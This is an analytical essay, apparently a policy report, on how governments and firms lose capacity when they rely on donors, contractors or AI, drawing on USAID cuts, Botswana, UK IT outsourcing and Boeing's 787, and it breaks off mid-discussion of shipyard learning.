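In January 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid, and by March it had announced that it was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. Other donors were cutting too. According to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, official aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Unlike the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the cuts hit many countries that were not at war, so they show more clearly how ordinary government work depends on donors.

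Kenya lost access to electronic medical records. Its health ministry managed the system for patient data in public clinics, but a USAID-funded organization ran the server. The system went offline when the United States ordered USAID-funded organizations to stop work, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that supports such systems. Civil society groups wrote to Kenya's data protection commissioner that clinics around the country had gone back to paper registers. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) cited media reports that national health statistics were also inaccessible.

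Powell and Badiee (2026) report in *A Year After USAID* that Zambia temporarily lost access to important health data and that Ethiopia's livestock information systems stopped. They work for organizations that advise governments on data, and they give few details about either case. The partnership also heard informally in 2025 that health systems in Ghana and medical supply systems in Tanzania were at risk, but those reports don't show that the systems failed.

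In April and May 2025, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 34 government clinics and hospitals in Zambia and 330 of their workers for *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (2026). At 24 of the facilities, or 71 percent, a senior staff member said the cuts in US aid had brought changes. Workers described shortages of medicines and tests, layoffs of colleagues whose pay came from the United States, and more difficulty working with electronic records. The researchers chose the facilities deliberately, partly to evaluate a charity's programme, so the 71 percent does not apply to Zambia as a whole. They also had no measurements from before the cuts, and relied on what staff remembered and what staff thought had caused the changes.

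Statistical offices lost money in many more countries. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports on a UN survey of these offices in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January of that year, including all 11 in low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 household surveys; the offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Only 52 percent of the offices contacted took part, and those in trouble may have been more eager to answer, or too stretched to do so.

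Of the 45 offices, 80 percent had lost money from or through international organizations and 71 percent had lost money from their own governments, so USAID was not the only cause of the losses. The UN had begun surveying the offices because of trouble at the Demographic and Health Surveys, a mostly USAID-funded programme that had collected comparable health data in more than 90 countries. The United States cancelled the programme's contract, but other donors later gave it enough money for about three more years.

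### Lost money or missing know-how?

One way to tell a shortage of money from a loss of capacity is to ask whether the same people could resume the work if a different donor restored the money next month. If they could, they lacked only money. HIV testing comes close to this case. The Center for Global Development found that testing supported by PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme, fell by more than 30 percent in the average country after early 2025 and then largely rebounded. The data are partial and unverified, but a recovery within months suggests that most of the staff and routines had survived. It does not show that countries could have managed without PEPFAR.

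Statistical offices also asked for money more often than for anything else, whatever the subject of the question, but many wanted technical help with designing surveys, running them and combining the data too. The two needs are hardest to separate where one donor met both. *Navigating Uncertainty*, an article on the future of Nepal's main health surveys, reports that USAID had paid for them and provided technical help with planning and carrying them out. Preparations for the 2026 and 2027 rounds suffered when the programme ended, and money alone from a new donor might not be enough to replace it.

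Losing money can also mean losing know-how. Zambia has about one doctor for every 12,000 people. When a health worker is laid off, the clinic loses that person's skill, and may not get it back if the worker moves abroad or changes profession. *When health data go dark*, by a group of researchers and health workers, gives a similar warning about the survey programme, which had work under way in 25 countries when it stopped. A short interruption may do lasting damage if the specialists find other jobs.

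Kenya's medical records fit neither category very well. Clinic staff had presumably not forgotten how to use the system, and the ministry already managed it, but the ministry did not control the server. An institution that rents its AI from a single supplier could find itself in the same position. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, called for "secure, locally managed data systems", TechCabal reported. Moving the server would not be enough, because the ministry would also need people who can maintain it and a budget to pay them. A Kenyan government report described by Mwananchi warned that the cuts would also affect the maintenance and management of systems for vaccines, blood donations and HIV care.

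Little evidence shows which locally run systems kept working. Karim (2026), in *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech*, argues that countries which built their own digital health systems did not see them break. He co-founded a Bangladeshi health platform, so he has an interest in the answer. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar systems with different owners. The UN survey provides only weak evidence. In upper-middle-income countries, more than three-quarters of the affected surveys were still going ahead, compared with about a third in poorer countries. Richer countries have more money and trained staff as well as more control, so any of these could explain the gap. Kenya's paper registers, a much slower local system, did keep working.

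### Village councils take over the schools

An experiment in Afghanistan separated management ability from money better than any of these cases. After 2001, international charities ran small primary schools in remote villages, often in homes or mosques, and planned to eventually hand them over to the education ministry. Three years after earlier handovers in 209 villages, 77 percent of the villages had lost their schools and had no substitute nearby. Parents badly wanted the schools and donors had billions of dollars in unspent reconstruction funds, so the failure lay somewhere between the donors and the villages.

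*Can Communities Take Charge?* (Burde, Middleton and colleagues, 2023) tested handing schools to a different recipient, the elected village council. The researchers worked with the government and two charities in 132 villages across six provinces. In 64 villages, chosen at random, the council took over the school for the 2017 school year. It hired, paid and monitored the teachers and found space and supplies, using monthly funds sent through the government. In the other 68 villages, the charities stayed in charge. The researchers did not compare the councils with the ministry, because they expected ministry schools to close and thought it wrong to impose that on children.

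The councils were not expected to beat the charities. They only had to avoid doing much worse, given that they cost less. A charity-run school cost $6,439 per village each year and a council-run school $3,457, or about 54 percent as much. Burde and colleagues therefore set the largest loss they would accept as

benefit of the charity-run school × (1 − council cost ÷ charity cost).

A council that cost 54 percent as much had to preserve at least 54 percent of the benefit. For attendance, the largest acceptable loss was 6.4 percentage points, which implies that the charities' schools had raised attendance by about 14 points.

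The councils ran their schools about as well as the charities ran theirs. Attendance was 2 points lower than in the charities' schools, and the data ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a loss of more than 5.8 points. Reading and maths scores were lower by a negligible 0.016 standard deviations, and parents were about equally satisfied. The researchers found no sign that girls or ethnic minorities did worse under the councils, and teachers reported being paid more regularly. The councils' schools also cost less. Much of the saving came from supervision, because council members already lived in the village and the charities had to send people there.

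Attendance met the standard more narrowly than the 2-point difference suggests. A loss of 5.8 points would have erased about two-fifths of the original gain, and the trial could not rule out a loss nearly that large. The results on parents' views of teacher quality were inconclusive. The council members also worked without pay, which they might not do indefinitely. Burde and colleagues calculate that the government could have spent at least $250 more a year per village to pay them and still met the attendance standard.

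The councils also had relevant experience, because they came out of a national programme, begun in 2003, that had let villages choose and run their own building projects. Before the handover, the researchers assessed how well the councils managed, then gave them three to five days of training in running a school. The training added one new task to an organization that already knew how to handle money and answer to its neighbours, so this case does not show that a few days of training alone can replace a charity.

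When the trial's funding ended, most of the schools closed. A year later, schools were open in 28 percent of the villages where councils had run them and 31 percent of those where the charity had. This comparison covers only about 60 villages, because the other charity unexpectedly raised money and kept its schools going. That is too few to detect a moderate difference, but there is no sign that a council's year of practice made its school more likely to survive. The councils had just shown that they could manage a school, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the closures. They lacked a reliable source of money and a ministry committed to supporting them.

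Burde and colleagues report that most of the councils outlasted the government that had created them, remaining in place after the Taliban takeover and continuing to help distribute international humanitarian aid. They base this on conversations with researchers and aid organizations, including one that works through the councils, so it is an informed impression rather than a count.

### Botswana hired the outsiders itself

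The Afghan councils could run a school but did not control its funding, whereas Botswana's government controlled both the work and the budget. At independence in 1966, Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world, and its citizens held only 27.5 percent of professional and administrative civil service posts. Foreign experts filled many of the others. This was substitution on a large scale, yet *Taking Charge of Technical Cooperation* (Land 2002) counts the country as a success.

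Botswana treated foreign experts as members of staff. Most held regular posts that would still exist after they left, and few worked in special projects or as advisers. They had contracts with the government and answered to it first and to the donor second. The office that managed the civil service decided where the country needed them, as part of its general staffing plan, and oversaw their replacement by citizens. It sometimes delayed that replacement in technical fields so that the work would not suffer. The government was willing to depend on outsiders for longer if it could choose them.

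Aid money went through the same system. Every project had to fit a national development plan that parliament had approved, and only the finance ministry could sign an agreement with a donor. The ministry negotiated with donors one at a time because it thought that meeting them as a group would weaken its position. It steered them towards the sectors that suited them and turned down aid when it judged that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Cambodia's government, by contrast, rarely had much say even over who came. But critics said that the finance ministry's central control left too little room for local government and civil society.

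Aid paid for 45 percent of government spending in 1973, 20 percent in 1982 and 5 percent in 1993. Most donors had left by 2002, and the government then recruited foreign specialists directly for the posts it still couldn't fill. It passed the replacement test because it could change its source of expertise without losing the function. Land describes the handover of posts to citizens as widespread but gives no later figure to compare with the 27.5 percent, so it isn't clear how far the country replaced foreign skill with its own.

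Other countries could copy Botswana's rules more easily than its circumstances. Diamonds, discovered soon after independence, gave the government its own money to pay civil servants properly, cover running costs and refuse offers of support. Botswana also had free elections, stable politics and working audits, which made donors more willing to let it manage their money. Land cites an observation that many other African countries had set up the same planning structures, but Botswana's had not collapsed. His study reviews existing literature and has no comparison country, so it cannot show how much the rules would have achieved without the diamonds.

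Poor countries sometimes refuse aid. Zimbabwe and Zambia suspended or rejected American health agreements because of concerns about sovereignty and data sharing, according to The Standard's *Zimbabwe, Zambia now reject US health funding deal over data fears*. Refusing aid lets a country keep control, but a poor country may have to leave the work undone until it finds the money elsewhere.

### Smarter assistance

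Donors have tried to redesign technical assistance so that less disappears when it ends. In his British guide, Whaites sets out four principles for what he calls "smart" assistance:

- **Start with a diagnosis.** Advisers and officials study together how the organization really works, for example by mapping each step of a process and finding where it gets stuck. They can repeat the exercise later to see whether anything has improved.
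- **Work with the organization.** The adviser's counterpart is a team or a system instead of one official, who might leave.
- **Be constructively political.** Advisers help to build agreement for a reform, and never use office politics to make themselves needed.
- **Reward success.** An adviser who writes a better education strategy has not succeeded unless the ministry becomes better at writing one.

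These principles address many of the complaints about the older model, but the last principle deals only with the adviser's incentives. Afghan units had a reason to look weak when a better rating meant losing support, and a ministry might too. Botswana's officials had less to fear from progress because their posts and salaries did not depend on the donor staying.

Whaites says smart assistance fits well with problem-driven iterative adaptation, or PDIA, which Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock proposed in 2012 as a way out of the capability traps they had described. Officials begin with a problem they care about, such as clinics running out of a drug, rather than with a ready-made reform. They break the problem into its causes, try a small change to one of them, check what happened, adjust and try again. Their superiors have to give them room to experiment, and the people who will carry out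 the change take part from the start. Because the officials do the work themselves, they should still know how to do it when the outsiders leave.

Neither approach appears to have faced a test as strong as the Afghan school trial. Whaites offers no evaluation and only one example, in which an unnamed organization helped to reform farm subsidies in an unnamed African country. The evidence for PDIA comes mainly from case studies, many by people who developed or use the method. Such studies can show how a team solved a problem, but a team that volunteers for months of extra effort might have improved anyway. Researchers could address this by randomly choosing which of the departments that volunteer will use the method. They would also need to return a year or two after the advisers and the money had gone, because the Afghan schools looked like a success until then.

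## What did governments and firms lose when they contracted work out?

Botswana kept control of its foreign experts because its own officials chose, supervised and eventually paid them. Rich governments and large companies have more money and more trained staff than Botswana had, yet some have hired contractors they could not judge or easily replace. Contracting out means paying an outside firm for work an organization could do itself. It often saves money and does not have to reduce capacity, but the staff who leave may be the ones who knew how to buy the work well.

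Buying something complicated takes skill at every stage. A highway agency that wants a road resurfaced has to work out what the road needs, draw up plans and estimate a fair price. If the plans leave out a drain, the contractor will charge extra to add one. The agency then has to spot unrealistically low bids, inspect the work and negotiate changes when the ground differs from the drawings. British auditors call an organization that can do all this an "intelligent client". The OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* warns that relying too much on suppliers "hollows out the internal knowledge and judgement" that governments need to hold those suppliers to account.

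The informed-buyer argument also holds that people mostly learn to judge work by doing some of it. An organization that contracts out a whole function still has its experienced staff at first, and they can supervise the contractor well. After they retire, no job in the organization trains anyone to take their place. A third contract can therefore go badly even if the first went well with the same supplier and terms.

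### Why contract out at all?

A firm that collects rubbish for thirty towns can afford better trucks and a specialist mechanic, and it risks losing the work if it charges too much. *Competitive Tendering and Efficiency* (Domberger, Meadowcroft and Thompson, 1986) compared the cost of refuse collection across local councils in England and Wales. Costs were about 22 percent lower where a private firm had won the work in a competition and about 17 percent lower where the council's own crew had won it, so most of the saving seems to have come from the competition. Refuse collection is also easy to check, because residents complain when it doesn't happen.

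Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why the same approach can fail when quality is hard to write into a contract. In their model, a provider can put effort *e* into cutting costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid. This saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. A private contractor keeps the whole saving, and so continues until one more unit of effort saves only what it costs:

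c′(e) = 1

The best result for society would also count the harm to quality:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor therefore cuts costs too far whenever cutting does damage. Public employees have too little reason to cut costs or improve the service, because they need their manager's approval for a change and get only part of the benefit. Contracting out works better when the damage is small or the contract can prevent it. Hart and colleagues applied the model to prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards, and thought the case against private prisons was fairly strong.

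Their model assumes that the government can see quality fall but cannot prove it in court. A buyer that has lost its experts may not see the fall at all, which would leave it worse off than the government in the model.

US cities seem to take these difficulties into account. Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, combined data on how cities provide their services with officials' ratings of how hard each service is to contract for. Cities were less likely to hire private firms for services whose contracts were hard to write and monitor. This finding is about what city managers choose, so it is good evidence of what works only if they usually choose well.

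### Highway agencies and their engineers

American highway agencies plan and supervise roads but pay private firms to build them, which makes them useful for studying organizations that contract work out. For *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (2025), Liscow, Slattery and Nober surveyed 123 agency employees across all 50 states and 211 contractors in 47 states. They asked both groups about the same hypothetical project, resurfacing five miles of a two-lane highway, and collected the actual costs of five similar projects in each state.

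Officials and contractors both thought that weak agencies made roads more expensive. Understaffing worried 88 percent of the officials and 59 percent of the contractors. Reliance on consultants raised costs, according to 64 percent of officials and 78 percent of contractors. State highway employment fell by 20 percent between 1997 and 2021, according to Census figures. One contractor complained that outside inspectors "just show up and ask you if everything is correct", then copy down the contractor's own quantities. If this is common, some states are paying for inspections that don't independently check contractors' work.

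The comparison of costs between states is weaker evidence. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), an earlier draft by Liscow, Nober and Slattery, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in reported consultant costs was associated with almost 20 percent higher costs, or about $70,000 per lane-mile. But the researchers compared costs with 79 survey answers, and few of the links remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. States with more highway employees per resident also had lower costs, though the estimate (−0.263, with a standard error of 0.164) is compatible with no relationship. The researchers also acknowledge that a state with difficult roads might need more consultants and pay more per mile without either causing the other.

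California offers a better test because its records link each project to the engineers who ran it. Liscow and colleagues measured an engineer's quality by pay, after adjusting for job title and year. The state's pay schedule is rigid, so an engineer who earns more than others with the same title has usually won raises through experience or performance. Across about 1,700 projects, a project head one standard deviation better than another delivered a road for about 11 percent less per mile. Moving from a head at the 25th percentile of quality to one at the 75th saved 14 percent, or $384,000 on the median project. The engineers who supervised construction had no detectable effect on total costs by themselves, probably because planning had already determined most of those costs.

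California's managers tend to give their most experienced engineers the largest and most complex projects, which should make good engineers look expensive. This result is therefore unlikely to come from good engineers getting easier projects. However, the pay measure is a rough guide to skill and is only loosely related to years of experience.

Retirements provide a separate test, since their timing depends largely on pension rules. When an extra 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the projects it awarded that year cost 4.3 percent more on average and took about 12 days longer. The cost increase for the median project was about half as large and could be due to chance, so a few costly projects may account for much of the average increase. Liscow and colleagues estimate that if 60 engineers retired across California, the state would save $14.4 million in pay but spend an extra $80.2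 million on roads. Some of that extra spending may come from the remaining engineers' heavier workload rather than from lost knowledge.

The California results support the claim that a buyer needs skilled people of its own, but they do not measure the effect of contracting out, because private firms built the roads in every case. California's engineers plan projects and manage contracts, and the study cannot show whether they would be as good at judging contractors if consultants did all the planning.

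### Hospitals and management consultants

*The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers between 120 and 128 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from 2009/10 to 2012/13. Each trust spent an average of £1.2 million a year on advice from consultants. The paper compares this spending with an official cost index, on which 100 means a trust's treatments cost the national average and 110 means they cost 10 percent more.

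Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index and, on a second measure, about £880 in extra costs on top of the fees. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the trusts spent about £325 million each on average, so a 0.1 percent rise in costs would be about £325,000. The direction of the result is clearer than its size. A separate test found no significant link between spending on consultants and patients' experience of their care, so there was no sign that the money had improved quality.

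The link between consultancy spending and inefficiency might arise because struggling hospitals hire more consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for each trust's earlier efficiency and by looking at the previous year's consultancy spending, and the link remained. In another test, poor efficiency did not predict later spending on consultants. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but they can't exclude a change that affects both efficiency and spending, such as a new manager who inherits a crisis and calls in a consulting firm. The researchers also cite how well their model fits the data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hospital's costs last year will predict its costs this year almost regardless of what else is in the model.

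The study did not measure hospital managers' skills, so it cannot show that consultants eroded them. Follow-up research by Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi gives the possibility a little support. They found that spending on consultancy was strongly linked to earlier use of consultants, even where they had failed to improve performance. A hospital that keeps hiring consultants may have become dependent on them, or it may have a lasting problem or a manager who finds an outside opinion useful in arguments with colleagues. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* recommends using the health service's own consultants in most cases, because the knowledge then stays inside the service.

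### How Britain gave up its computer staff

The British government contracted out computing as well as advice. In 1994 the Inland Revenue, then the tax authority, signed a ten-year contract with the American firm EDS and transferred about 2,000 of its computer staff to the company. Other departments made similar deals. The logic was reasonable, since computing was changing quickly and large technology firms could offer better careers and newer equipment than a tax office could.

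The tax authority did replace EDS in 2004 with a group led by Capgemini, under a contract called Aspire. Many of the staff who ran the systems moved from one company to the other, so much of the working knowledge belonged to people whom the government did not employ. In *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), the National Audit Office expected spending to reach £10.4 billion by 2017, compared with £4.1 billion in the original plan. Some of the difference came from three extra years and a lot of extra work, but the authority did not have to test the price of that work against rival bids.

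The 2011 parliamentary committee report *Government and IT — "A Recipe for Rip-Offs"* blamed both the small group of large suppliers and the government's own lack of skill. At the time, the health service was abandoning a national records programme that had cost billions of pounds. Poor oversight could also do harm without overspending, most notoriously when the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls created by errors in Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system.

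### Rebuilding since 2011

The Government Digital Service (GDS) was an attempt to bring some of this skill back. It combined six parts of government and opened its new offices in December 2011 (Government Digital Service, *New home for GDS*, 2011). Its designers and programmers built GOV.UK, a single website that replaced 1,882 separate government sites within three years. GDS also helped the Cabinet Office scrutinize departments' technology spending, and in 2014 ministers announced that they would not normally approve IT contracts worth more than £100 million. As Aspire ended, the tax authority took some of the work back through a company it owned and divided the rest among several suppliers.

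Under the old contracts, one large firm had made sure that everyone else's systems worked together. Once those contracts were broken up, departments had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves, but according to Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up Big IT* (2025), they hadn't first rebuilt the engineering and commercial skill to do it.

Universal Credit, a benefit that replaced six others, shows that recovery was possible. The programme struggled badly at first and had to start again in 2013, when the welfare department gave its own staff a much larger part in designing and building a new version. Two later reports describe different parts of this history. The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) lists Universal Credit among five programmes whose commercial approach contributed to their troubles, and the Department for Science,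 Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) lists it among the country's standout digital services.

Those five troubled programmes ran at least 29 years late in total and cost over £3 billion more than originally forecast, an overrun of at least 26 percent. The auditors also report that commercial teams sometimes deleted requirements that engineers considered essential for maintaining a system, and counted the deletions as savings. Several chief digital officers said they could be left out of a purchase until someone had approved the business case or signed the contract. In these cases the department still employed people with the right knowledge, but they had no authority to use it.

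By 2025, Britain's public sector was still buying most of its technical skill from outside. It spent £26 billion on digital technology in 2023, with less than a fifth going to permanent staff and 55 percent to contractors, consultants and firms that run systems for their customers. A contractor in central government cost about three times as much as a civil servant. Limits on headcount help explain this choice, because a manager who can't add a civil servant can often still hire a contractor. Low pay also makes permanent staff harder to recruit. A technical architect earned about 36 percent less in the civil service than in the private sector, and half of all digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024. Only 28 percent of the leaders surveyed thought their organization had enough skill to monitor its suppliers and improve their performance.

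The UK government plans to double the share of civil servants in digital jobs, from about 5 percent to 10 percent by 2030. Officials expect this to replace about 7,000 contractors and save up to half a billion pounds a year (Trendall, 2025, *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*). In July 2026, the senior official in charge told MPs that the share was still about 5 percent and that the government had no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it would need (Mian, 2026). His department had planned to publish its workforce strategy in June (Government Digital Service, *Digital, data and AI specialists*), but he now promised it for the third quarter.

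Departments could also meet the 10 percent headcount target by hiring more project managers, and still depend just as much on contractors for engineering. The civil service has about two technical specialists for every non-technical person in a digital job, while the best private firms have four.

Other news from 2026 is mixed at best. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called for each department to publish a plan for using fewer contractors, and warned about dependence on Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) complained that officials had marked some of its recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out. In July, the UK government moved GDS to the culture ministry, according to its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*,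 after moving it from the Cabinet Office to the science department in 2024. The 2025 review had blamed the limited reach of such central teams partly on uneven funding and a lack of lasting support from senior leaders, and repeated moves are unlikely to help.

National Savings & Investments, a state-owned savings bank, shows how long the effects of contracting out can last. It handed its operations to a single contractor in 1999 and is now trying to move to several suppliers through a £3 billion modernization programme. Horton (2026), in *PAC*, reports that MPs think the programme lacks a workable plan and the skills to deliver it. The bank has the right to change supplier, but it is finding that doing so takes a lot of expertise.

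Taking work back can also be impractical. According to Civil Service World's *Shared services* (2026), the Cabinet Office defended outsourcing payroll and other office systems for one group of departments on the grounds that doing everything in house would have required more than 1,600 extra staff. Outsourcing payroll may well be right, since it is fairly easy to specify. But when headcount limits decide what gets outsourced, departments may also contract out work that is harder to specify.

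Nobody knows how the British government would have fared if it had kept its programmers in 1994. Low public pay would probably have driven many of them away anyway, and governments that build their own systems also produce expensive failures. The strongest evidence that contracting out did lasting damage is that departments have struggled to manage suppliers in the fifteen years since they began trying to recover.

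### Boeing and the 787

Boeing, a private company with far more freedom over pay, made a similar mistake. It had traditionally designed most of its airliners itself and sent suppliers detailed drawings. For the 787, launched in 2004, it asked about fifty main suppliers to design and build large sections, and to pay much of the development cost in return for later revenue. Japanese firms made the wings, and Italian and American firms made much of the fuselage. Tang and Zimmerman (2009), in *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks*, estimate that Boeing outsourced about 70 percent of the 787, compared with 35 to 50 percent of the older 737. Boeing hoped to cut development time from six years to four and the cost from $10 billion to $6 billion.

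The plan depended on suppliers delivering nearly finished sections that Boeing's workers could join in a few days. Some suppliers had never managed such a large job, and they passed parts of it to other firms that Boeing could not easily supervise. In 2007, sections reached Boeing's factory near Seattle missing much of their wiring and thousands of parts. Mechanics had to finish other companies' work, often without proper records of what was left to do. The 787 first flew in December 2009, more than two years late, and reached its first customer in September 2011, more than three years late.

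Boeing engineer L. J. Hart-Smith described the danger in his 2001 paper *Out-Sourced Profits*, before the programme began. He argued that a manufacturer that outsources work must still pay for engineers to support and check its suppliers, and that the whole product can perform no better than its least capable supplier allows. Jim Albaugh, who later ran Boeing's airliner business, admitted in 2011 that the company had given work to firms without the right experience and failed to provide enough oversight. He thought recovering had cost Boeing far more than keeping the key technologies closer to home would have.

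Boeing then took back part of the work. In 2008 and 2009 it bought the South Carolina factories that made and joined the rear and middle sections of the fuselage. The purchase from one supplier, Vought, cost about $1 billion, including advance payments that Boeing agreed to write off. For its next large airliner, the 777X, Boeing built a factory to make the composite wings itself. In December 2025 it completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the nose section of the 787 in a plant that Boeing had sold twenty years earlier.

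The delays had other causes besides outsourcing. The 787 was the first large airliner with a fuselage and wings made mostly of carbon-fibre composite, and a strike stopped work for eight weeks in 2008. Complicated aircraft can also be delayed by problems inside a single company. Airbus's A380 was about two years late, largely because engineers at its own French and German sites had used incompatible design software and the wiring did not fit.

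When the 787 ran into trouble, Boeing probably still knew how to build an aircraft, since its engineers had designed the 777 in the 1990s, but it had stopped applying that knowledge to its suppliers' work. Its knowledge may be why it could recover by sending its own engineers to the suppliers and then buying some of the factories, an option few customers could afford. Owning the factories did not guarantee good work, however. Between 2021 and 2022 Boeing halted most 787 deliveries for more than a year, partly because of tiny gaps where fuselage sections joined, including sections from its own South Carolina plant.

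### Knowing more than you make

Aircraft engine makers handled a similar problem better. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) examines how these firms moved from mechanical to digital engine controls. They bought much of the detailed design and production from specialist suppliers but kept engineers and research programmes in the technologies they had stopped making, so they knew more than their own production required.

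Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons why this was worth the expense. Different parts of an engine improve at different speeds, so a firm has to understand a new kind of control well enough to redesign everything around it. The parts also affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict, so a contract can't specify everything in advance. When a new control behaves oddly in a test, someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the control, the fuel system or the way they interact, and a supplier who understands only one part may not be able to.

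By the same reasoning, a firm can safely know less about a part when the technology is stable and the part affects the rest of the machine in familiar ways. Someone who buys standard bolts, for example, needs to know only their size and strength. The study covers a few successful firms in one industry, so it cannot show that firms that did not keep their knowledge did worse. But it describes a workable middle course between a firm making everything itself and relying on suppliers to understand what it buys.

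### When contracting out works

The first difference between collecting refuse and building the 787 is how easily the buyer can check the work. A council knows the same day whether its rubbish has been collected, but Boeing discovered some suppliers' mistakes only when the sections of the plane arrived. When faults take years to appear, a contractor can save money at the buyer's expense for most of the contract.

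Competition also has to last beyond the first contract. Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, estimates that one more bidder lowers the price of a state highway project by 10 percent, yet a third of contracts attract only one or two bids. In California, the quality of the engineer heading the project mattered most where few of the eligible firms bid. A good engineer may attract more bidders with clear plans and a reputation for fairness, or may negotiate better when there is nobody else to hire. Skilled buyers are therefore most valuable in markets where contracting out is already risky. Cloud computing is one such market, because three companies hold more than 60 percent of it worldwide and switching between them can be slow and disruptive.

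The buyer also needs the means to act on what it knows, which may include rights to its data and designs, a second supplier, or enough money to take over a factory. These are easiest to secure before signing, when the supplier still wants the contract, and the same is true of contracts for AI.

Finally, some of the buyer's staff have to keep doing work that teaches them to judge what contractors do. Planning roads seems to be enough for California's engineers, and the engine makers relied on research and testing. None of these studies establishes the minimum amount of such work, which probably depends on how quickly the technology changes. A team that writes one part of a computer system will understand its suppliers' code better than a team that only reads their monthly reports. Such a team can look wasteful because a contractor could do its work for less, and the budget may not show what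 it saves on every other contract.

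## How fast does an organization forget what it stops doing?

How much work an organization should keep for its own staff depends partly on how quickly it would lose the ability to do the rest. Organizational forgetting is the loss of know-how through disuse, staff turnover or lost records. It happens even in well-run offices, as people retire and memories of unusual cases fade. Staff normally replace the lost know-how by learning from their work. Delegation can therefore reduce capacity without making anyone forget faster, because staff who do less of the work learn less from it.

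### A simple model

Suppose an organization loses a fixed fraction *d* of its capacity each year and gains up to *L* points from practice. If AI does a share *s* of the work, staff learn only from the rest:

capacity next year = (1 − d) × capacity now + L × (1 − s)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that capacity starts at 100, d = 0.2 and L = 20. While staff do all the work, the organization loses 20 points a year and gains 20, so capacity stays at 100. Then it delegates 80 percent of the work. It still loses a fifth of its capacity each year, but now it gains only 4 points. Capacity falls to 84 after one year, 71 after two and 61 after three. The fall slows as there is less to lose, and capacity eventually settles at 20, where the yearly loss and gain are both 4 points.

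Output need not fall during this time if the AI does its share well. But if staff need a capacity of 50 to audit the AI's work, they lose the ability to do so during the fifth year, when their capacity falls from 53 to 46.

Capacity settles at L × (1 − s) ÷ d. With these numbers, that equals the percentage of work that staff keep, so an organization that wants to stay above 50 has to keep more than half the work. If it both forgot and learned half as fast (d = 0.1 and L = 10), capacity would still settle at 20, but staff would not fail the audit test until year ten, which would give managers more time to notice the problem.

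The model's least realistic assumption is probably that all work is equally instructive. Examiners who keep the hardest fifth of a benefits office's claims may learn much more than those who keep the easiest fifth. Examiners may also learn something from reviewing AI drafts, though measuring how much would take experiments on individual users.

### Why recovery can take longer than decline

In this version of the model, an organization that takes back all its work after eight years of delegation can audit again within two years. Recovery is fairly easy because the model adds 20 points of learning a year no matter how few experts remain, whereas in a real office somebody has to teach the new staff.

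Suppose instead that teaching works normally while capacity is at least 50, and that below 50 the yearly gain is

20 × (1 − s) × (capacity ÷ 50)²

The square reflects a shortage of both teachers and teaching time. An office with half the experts it needs has half as many teachers, and each may have only half as much time to teach because the hard cases fall on fewer people. In that case, new staff learn a quarter as much. The table shows how long an organization would need to return above 50 after taking back all its work.

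| Years of delegation | Recovery if teaching never weakens | Recovery if teaching depends on experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 8 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 2 years | Never |

After eight years, capacity in the second case is down to 30. The fall from 53 took about four years, but climbing back to 53 takes seven. After ten years, capacity is 21, which is too low to recover. At 25, the organization would gain 5 points a year from practice and lose 5 to forgetting. Below that, it loses more than it gains, so capacity keeps falling even though people are doing all the work again.

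The model's result that capacity never recovers past some point depends on its assumption about teaching. If the yearly gain were proportional to capacity instead of to its square, capacity would always recover, though slowly. No study shows which curve fits a real office, so the model can only show that a point of no return is possible.

An organization can also recover lost skills by hiring outside experts. Britain did something like this with its Astute-class submarines. Its builders had gone years without designing a new submarine when they began the class, and the first boat fell badly behind schedule. According to RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), the government and the shipbuilder, BAE Systems, arranged in 2003 for engineers from the American company Electric Boat to help. This worked because the United States had kept building submarines. If every benefits office delegated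 the same kind of claims to AI in the same decade, there might be few experienced examiners left to hire.

### What shipyards forgot

Capacity doesn't appear in company accounts, so economists usually estimate forgetting from how much labour it takes to make a product. American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and the later ones took far fewer hours of labour. Researchers had long attributed the drop to the total number of ships a yard had built, a measure in which a ship finished two years ago counts as much as one finished last month.

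Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience fade instead:

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + ships built this month

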